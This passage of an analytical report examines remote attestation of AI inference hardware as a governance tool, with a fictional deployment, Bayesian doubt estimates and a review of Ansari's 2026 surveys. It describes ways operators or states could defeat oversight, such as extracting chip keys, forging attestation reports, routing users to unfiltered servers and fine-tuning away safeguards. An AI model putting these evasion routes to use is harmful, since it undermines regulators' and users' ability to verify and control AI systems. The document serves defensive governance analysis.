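| List of machines or custody endorsement | Blocks only unlisted identities | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Identity from the owner or an inspector | Matters only on the day of issue; a second secret also blocks copied keys | Some changes invalidate the certificate | No effect | No effect | The new issuer decides |
| Public log | Exposes false certificates, but not copied keys | Exposes special versions if the report contains a hash | Exposes changes | Exposes changed ratings, but not hidden flaws | Exposes wrongful revocation |
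| Independent verifier | No effect | No effect | Can use an auditor's values | Can set a stricter minimum | Can overrule it |
| Open design | No effect | Makes backdoors easier to find | Others can calculate them if they can rebuild the firmware | Makes flaws easier to find | No effect |
| PUF | Leaves no factory secret to copy | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Same work on another manufacturer's chips | Exposes a wrong model, but not a leak | Exposes wrong answers, but not a leak | Exposes wrong answers, but not a leak | Exposes wrong answers, but not a leak | No effect |
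| **Still possible with all of them** | Pass off a fake chip as genuine before the owner or inspector certifies it | Leak prompts through closed firmware or a hidden circuit | Approve closed firmware that nobody else can check | Keep quiet about a flaw that nobody else has found | Refuse to supply chips or updates |

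## Deciding whether an attestation is good enough for its purpose

No attestation holds up against every adversary. Relying parties have to judge it against the adversary they worry about, so a report that satisfies one party may be nearly useless to another.

### A procedure for the relying party

The procedure has five steps. The first four each require documents from the operator.

1. **State the claim.** Write it as a sentence that could turn out to be false, and say which machines and dates it covers. "Our AI is secure" is too vague to check, but "from January to March, the audited model wrote every answer sold under this name" is specific enough. Demand a signed statement of the claim and a list of the machines.
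2. **Name the adversary and its access.** Demand records of who owns the building and the machines and who can administer them. Also get the chip manufacturer's published threat model, which lists the attacks that its protection doesn't cover.
3. **Check the coverage.** Demand a list of components that shows which ones the attestation measures, restricts or leaves out. Demand the measured configuration files, the audit report on the code, evidence that the binary came from that code, and the name of whoever calculated the reference value. Ask too for tests in which somebody altered a component and the verifier refused the report.
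4. **Check the key and who stands behind it.** Demand a complete attestation report that answers the relying party's own nonce, with its certificates. Demand the minimum firmware versions, the list of accepted chips and signed evidence of who holds them. A "verified" badge on a website is no substitute, because the operator can display one whatever its machines are running.
5. **Decide.** Go through the gaps that remain and ask whether this adversary could use any of them to make the claim false. If not, accept. If so, but other evidence covers each of those gaps, accept with conditions and an end date. Otherwise reject.

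Rejecting an attestation means only that the evidence doesn't establish the claim. The operator may still be telling the truth.

For step 2, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) has a useful grid that sorts adversaries by capability (low, medium or high) and by role: the developer who trains the model, the deployer who runs it, the user, and anyone who fine-tunes it or builds on it. A relying party should also record whether the adversary controls the host software, holds the machines or has influence over the manufacturer.

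### One deployment and three relying parties

Suppose that Larch, a fictional company, sells access to a language model with 70 billion parameters. It rents 40 servers from Fenwick, a fictional cloud provider whose data center holds 1,250. Each server has one AMD processor and eight NVIDIA GPUs, all in confidential mode. The model has no tools, and users' encrypted connections end inside the confidential virtual machine.

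An independent laboratory has audited the code, found that it doesn't store or forward prompts, rebuilt it from source and published the reference value. The attestation covers the deployment as follows.

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Firmware, kernel, boot arguments and startup program | Measured at launch |
| Weights, tokenizer and numerical precision | Measured through a hash tree whose root is in the boot arguments |
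| Drivers, inference engine, filter and feature flags | Measured through a configuration file that the startup program enforces |
| GPU firmware | Covered by each GPU's own report, which the startup program checks |
| Filter threshold | Restricted: Larch can only make the filter stricter |
| Hardware tables supplied by the hypervisor | Restricted: the firmware accepts only tables that the laboratory has signed |
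| System prompt and sampling settings | Unmeasured |
| Routing | Unmeasured, but the load balancer can't decrypt the traffic |
| Fenwick's other 1,210 servers | Outside the attestation |

Three relying parties now ask for a report. The measurements are the same each time, and every check passes.

The business customer is an insurance company that sends medical records to the model and wants to know that nobody at Fenwick can read them. Its adversary is a curious or bribed administrator who controls the hypervisor. The unmeasured system prompt matters little because the model has no tools. Bad routing could delay a request or direct it to the wrong server, but the insurer's software checks the attestation report and the connection key before sending anything.

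The hardware keys are also good enough for this purpose. AMD and NVIDIA have no reason to help a Fenwick administrator. A technician with the right equipment might extract a key from a server, so the insurer accepts only listed chips and asks for Fenwick's records of who has opened the cabinets. It then accepts the attestation, assuming that Fenwick's management would not attack its own servers. That seems reasonable, because the company could lose most of its customers if it were caught. An insurer that suspected the management should run the model somewhere else.

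The domestic regulator wants to know that every customer gets the audited model, with the settings the laboratory tested, and that the filter screens every request. Its adversary is Larch, which controls the service but doesn't hold the chips. The same unmeasured parts matter a good deal here, because Larch could write a system prompt that makes the model less cautious, or send some customers to an unattested server with no filter.

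The regulator can accept the attestation with conditions:

- Larch must have measured code hash the system prompt and sampling settings into a protected register, and must send each new version to the laboratory. Otherwise it has to drop "with the settings the laboratory tested" from its claim.
- Fenwick, rather than Larch, must sign the list of chips.
- The regulator buys access through ordinary accounts and checks where its connections end. If Larch sends 5% of connections to an unattested server at random, 59 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one, because 1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95.
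- The approval ends when Larch changes the measured software or somebody discloses a serious flaw in the hardware.

The test purchases work only if Larch can't recognize the regulator's accounts. If Larch owned the data center, the regulator would also need inspectors to confirm that nobody had tampered with the chips.

**The rival state.** Fenwick's data center is in country A, whose treaty with country B allows the data center to run approved models but not to train new ones using more than 10²⁴ operations. B's adversary is the government of A. Gloria Z contrasts a commercial operator that cuts corners with a state that may have large intelligence services, leverage over manufacturers and early physical access to data centers. The operator and the chip manufacturer, which a commercial customer can treat as separate, may also be working together.

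She divides the verifier's task into three questions: whether the declarations of work are accurate, whether the declared work follows the rules, and whether they leave any work out. Larch's attestation helps with the first two, but only for 320 of the data center's 10,000 GPUs. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, the other 9,680 could reach the treaty's limit in about 29 hours.

Suppose B therefore insists that all 1,250 servers attest. Each server has eight GPUs, so A could divert 1% of the GPUs by extracting the keys of one processor in each of 13 servers. Those servers could train a secret model while their forged reports showed the approved software. The GPUs' own reports wouldn't reveal this, because they don't cover the weights in GPU memory. If the government of A also had power over AMD, it might be able to forge the reports without opening any servers.

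B should reject the attestation as proof of compliance. B would need evidence that A can't produce by itself, such as identities that B's own inspectors put into the chips, along with an inventory and power measurements for the whole building.

### Why one report can have three values

The difference can be put in numbers. Let d be the relying party's doubt before it sees a report, meaning the probability that the claim is false. Let q be the probability that an operator making a false claim could still present a valid report. If an honest operator can always present one, the doubt that remains afterward is:

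**dq / (1 − d + dq)**

Suppose all three relying parties start with a doubt of 10%. The values of q below are only illustrations.

| Relying party | Adversary | q | Doubt after a valid report | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | Fenwick administrator | 1% | 0.1% | Accept |
| Regulator | Larch | 20% | 2.2% | Accept with conditions |
| Country B | Government of A | 90% | 9.1% | Reject |

The report removes nearly all of the insurer's doubt but hardly any of country B's. The regulator's conditions reduce doubt by lowering q. If the new measurements and test purchases cut q from 20% to 2%, the remaining doubt would fall from 2.2% to about 0.2%.

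Nobody can measure q precisely, but a relying party can often tell whether it is near 0 or near 1. How much doubt is acceptable depends on the consequences of being wrong, so a 2% doubt may be acceptable for a customer-service chatbot but far too high for a model that could help someone build a weapon.

### How Ansari rates attestation

Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, has rated attestation in two surveys of technical methods for governing AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which appeared in April 2026, covers 20 mechanisms in chips and data centers. *Beyond Training*, which appeared in September, covers 20 mechanisms that apply when a model answers requests. Both surveys use the same four ratings but define them differently.

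| | April: hardware | September: inference |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Functional prototypes or production systems exist | A major provider uses the underlying technology commercially |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Needs integration or scaling, over roughly 2 to 3 years |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but has no working prototype | Key components are missing; roughly 5 to 10 years |
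| Speculative | A concept with no clear way to build it | A concept with no production version |
| Rating for attestation | Requires R&D for proving what work an AI chip did; remote attestation is near-term on commercial TEEs, but requires R&D to resist states | Near-term |
| Role in domestic regulation | Among the best-suited mechanisms | Supporting |
| Role in an international treaty | Outside the core set | Central |
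| Role in industry self-regulation | Available | Blocked |

The readiness ratings differ partly because the April paper is mostly about training. It gave a low rating mainly because confidential computing didn't yet work across several GPUs, while frontier training uses hundreds or thousands. That reason is now weaker for inference, since NVIDIA supports up to eight GPUs in one confidential virtual machine, but eight is still far too few for a large training run.

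The two papers seem to contradict each other on self-regulation. The September paper rates attestation as blocked there because attestation needs an independent verifier, which the paper defines self-regulation as lacking. Ansari acknowledges that an industry group with accredited laboratories or independent auditors could raise the rating. Meta voluntarily hired auditors and had Cloudflare keep its log, so WhatsApp's service doesn't fit the narrow definition.

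The September paper also tests every mechanism against the 12 combinations of capability and role. Against the most capable deployer, such as a state that runs its own data centers, 17 of the 20 mechanisms are inadequate and none is adequate. Most fail because they depend on the platform's cooperation, and a state that hosts the model itself can switch off a filter or falsify a usage record.

Attestation is one of three mechanisms rated "partial" in that case, along with signatures on a model's tool calls and limits on how many requests a customer can make. A state can't easily forge a signature, but Ansari reasons that it might compromise the manufacturer's keys or the attestation system. This risk supports country B's decision. It also shows that attestation's "central" rating in a treaty describes what a group of states could organize together, such as a shared body that checks reports,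 not whether a determined state could subvert the reports.

Attestation works better against someone who fine-tunes a model to remove its safeguards. They can train the model to get around controls that depend on its behavior, but the changed weights no longer match the approved measurement. The September paper rates attestation as adequate against a fine-tuner of medium capability.

Some of the ratings are hard to defend. The paper rates attestation as only partial against a low-capability deployer but adequate against a medium-capability one, although the stronger adversary can presumably do everything the weaker one can. In explaining the state-level rating, the paper also counts the current lack of attestation in AI companies' APIs as a weakness, even though its method is to rate attestation as if companies will soon offer it there.

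Another reason for caution is that the ratings are best read as one informed person's structured judgment. Ansari assigned all the April ratings alone, from published literature. In September, a second person checked the readiness ratings of seven mechanisms, agreeing exactly on five and differing by one step on the other two. Nobody else checked the ratings by adversary or by type of governance.

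### Whether evidence of tampering is enough

The April paper argues that protection doesn't have to be unbreakable. For commercial cheats and well-funded criminals, it only has to make cheating more expensive than compliance. For states, Ansari proposes the standard that nuclear inspectors use, which is that an attack should leave evidence an inspector can find later. States could open and alter individual chips, but altering thousands would be implausibly expensive. The paper treats a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture as the more serious danger.

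This reasoning suits a device that limits what each chip can do, because a cheater would have to defeat the device in every chip it wanted to use. It is weaker for attestation, where one extracted key may be enough to cheat if the verifier accepts any genuine chip. Even when the verifier accepted only chips on a list, country A needed only 13 keys.

Inspectors could look for signs that somebody had opened those 13 servers. If they examined 100 of the 1,250 at random, they would have about a 66% chance of including at least one of the 13. They would still have to recognize the damage, and A could have extracted the keys before the first inspection.

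Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable now, but cites an audit framework by Brundage and colleagues, who don't consider its highest level feasible yet. That level combines short-notice inspections, hardware attestation and destructive tests on sample chips. A more protective design, FlexHEG, would put a separate monitoring processor in a sealed case and erase its secrets if somebody broke the seal. The April paper rates FlexHEG as requiring R&D, and FlexHEG's designers expect that achieving high physical security could take several years.

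### Which AI companies offer attested inference

Ansari reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documents confidential inference. Anthropic did publish design principles for it with Pattern Labs in 2025, but a company can publish a design without selling anything based on it. The September paper looked in product documentation for features that customers could use.

The documentation dates from 22 May 2026, so it doesn't cover anything either company has released since. Ansari also searched it by keyword instead of reading it in full, and could have missed a feature described in unexpected words. A customer can settle the matter by asking the company for an attestation report generated in response to the customer's own nonce, which a design paper can't replace.

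Google and Amazon both rent out machines with TEEs, but in May neither offered attested inference through its main model API. Ansari therefore attributes the gap to product decisions rather than missing technology. A business that needed attestation could rent one of these machines and run an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) on it, but it couldn't get attestation for a closed model called through the usual API.

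Ansari surveyed only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, leaving out Microsoft's OpenAI service because it largely duplicates OpenAI's own. The "near-term" rating therefore doesn't reflect the attested services that Apple, WhatsApp, Tinfoil and Microsoft already run. WhatsApp's service seems to meet the September definition of "currently deployable", so "near-term" fits the main developer interfaces better than the whole market.

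### Whether the law should require attestation

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Ansari compares this threshold with those in a revoked US executive order and an emerging, non-statutory UK code, and finds that none of the three imposes obligations on inference. The comparison covers only rules based on training compute. According to the September paper, there is also no regulatory framework yet for compelling attestation in a form that protects users' privacy.

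The main argument for requiring attestation is that it would give auditors evidence the operator can't simply write on its own. The rule could also protect privacy. Gloria Z argues that regulators can prevent misuse without collecting conversations by requiring every request to pass through attested safeguards. Ansari thinks companies could comply within two or three years by adapting hardware they already have.

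The main argument against a law requiring valid reports is that it would also restrict which chips operators may use, because somebody has to decide which manufacturers' certificates count. Operators with older GPUs would have to replace them, and a new chipmaker couldn't sell to regulated services until verifiers supported its product. A manufacturer that wrongly revoked a certificate could put a compliant service in breach of the law. According to the April paper, some cryptography is built into the hardware, so if researchers broke it, operators might have to replace their chips.

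Ansari warns that countries that import their chips will resist mechanisms that let a few chip-producing states, chiefly the United States, disable hardware remotely. If a service may operate only with a valid attestation report, whoever can invalidate the report has much the same power over the service, even though attestation doesn't switch the chip off.

An attestation requirement would also miss some of the people it is meant to control. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, there is no commercial service for a regulator to ask for a report. A determined state could forge a report. The requirement would mainly bind companies with customers and a reputation to protect, which are also the most likely to comply with ordinary audits.

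Gloria Z doubts that governments can compel companies quickly and would rather build on the privacy products that companies already have a commercial reason to develop. The April paper similarly warns against laws that depend on technology that isn't ready, because unenforceable rules damage a regulator's credibility.

A more limited rule could depend much less on approved chips. The law could require strong evidence of which model and filter are in use, and accept attestation as one way to provide it. An operator with unsupported chips could submit to frequent inspections and repeated tests instead. This would cost the regulator more, and the regulator would have to decide how many inspections are equivalent to a valid report. But a small company could stay in business without buying new hardware, and the regulator would have another source of evidence if a manufacturer's keys leaked.
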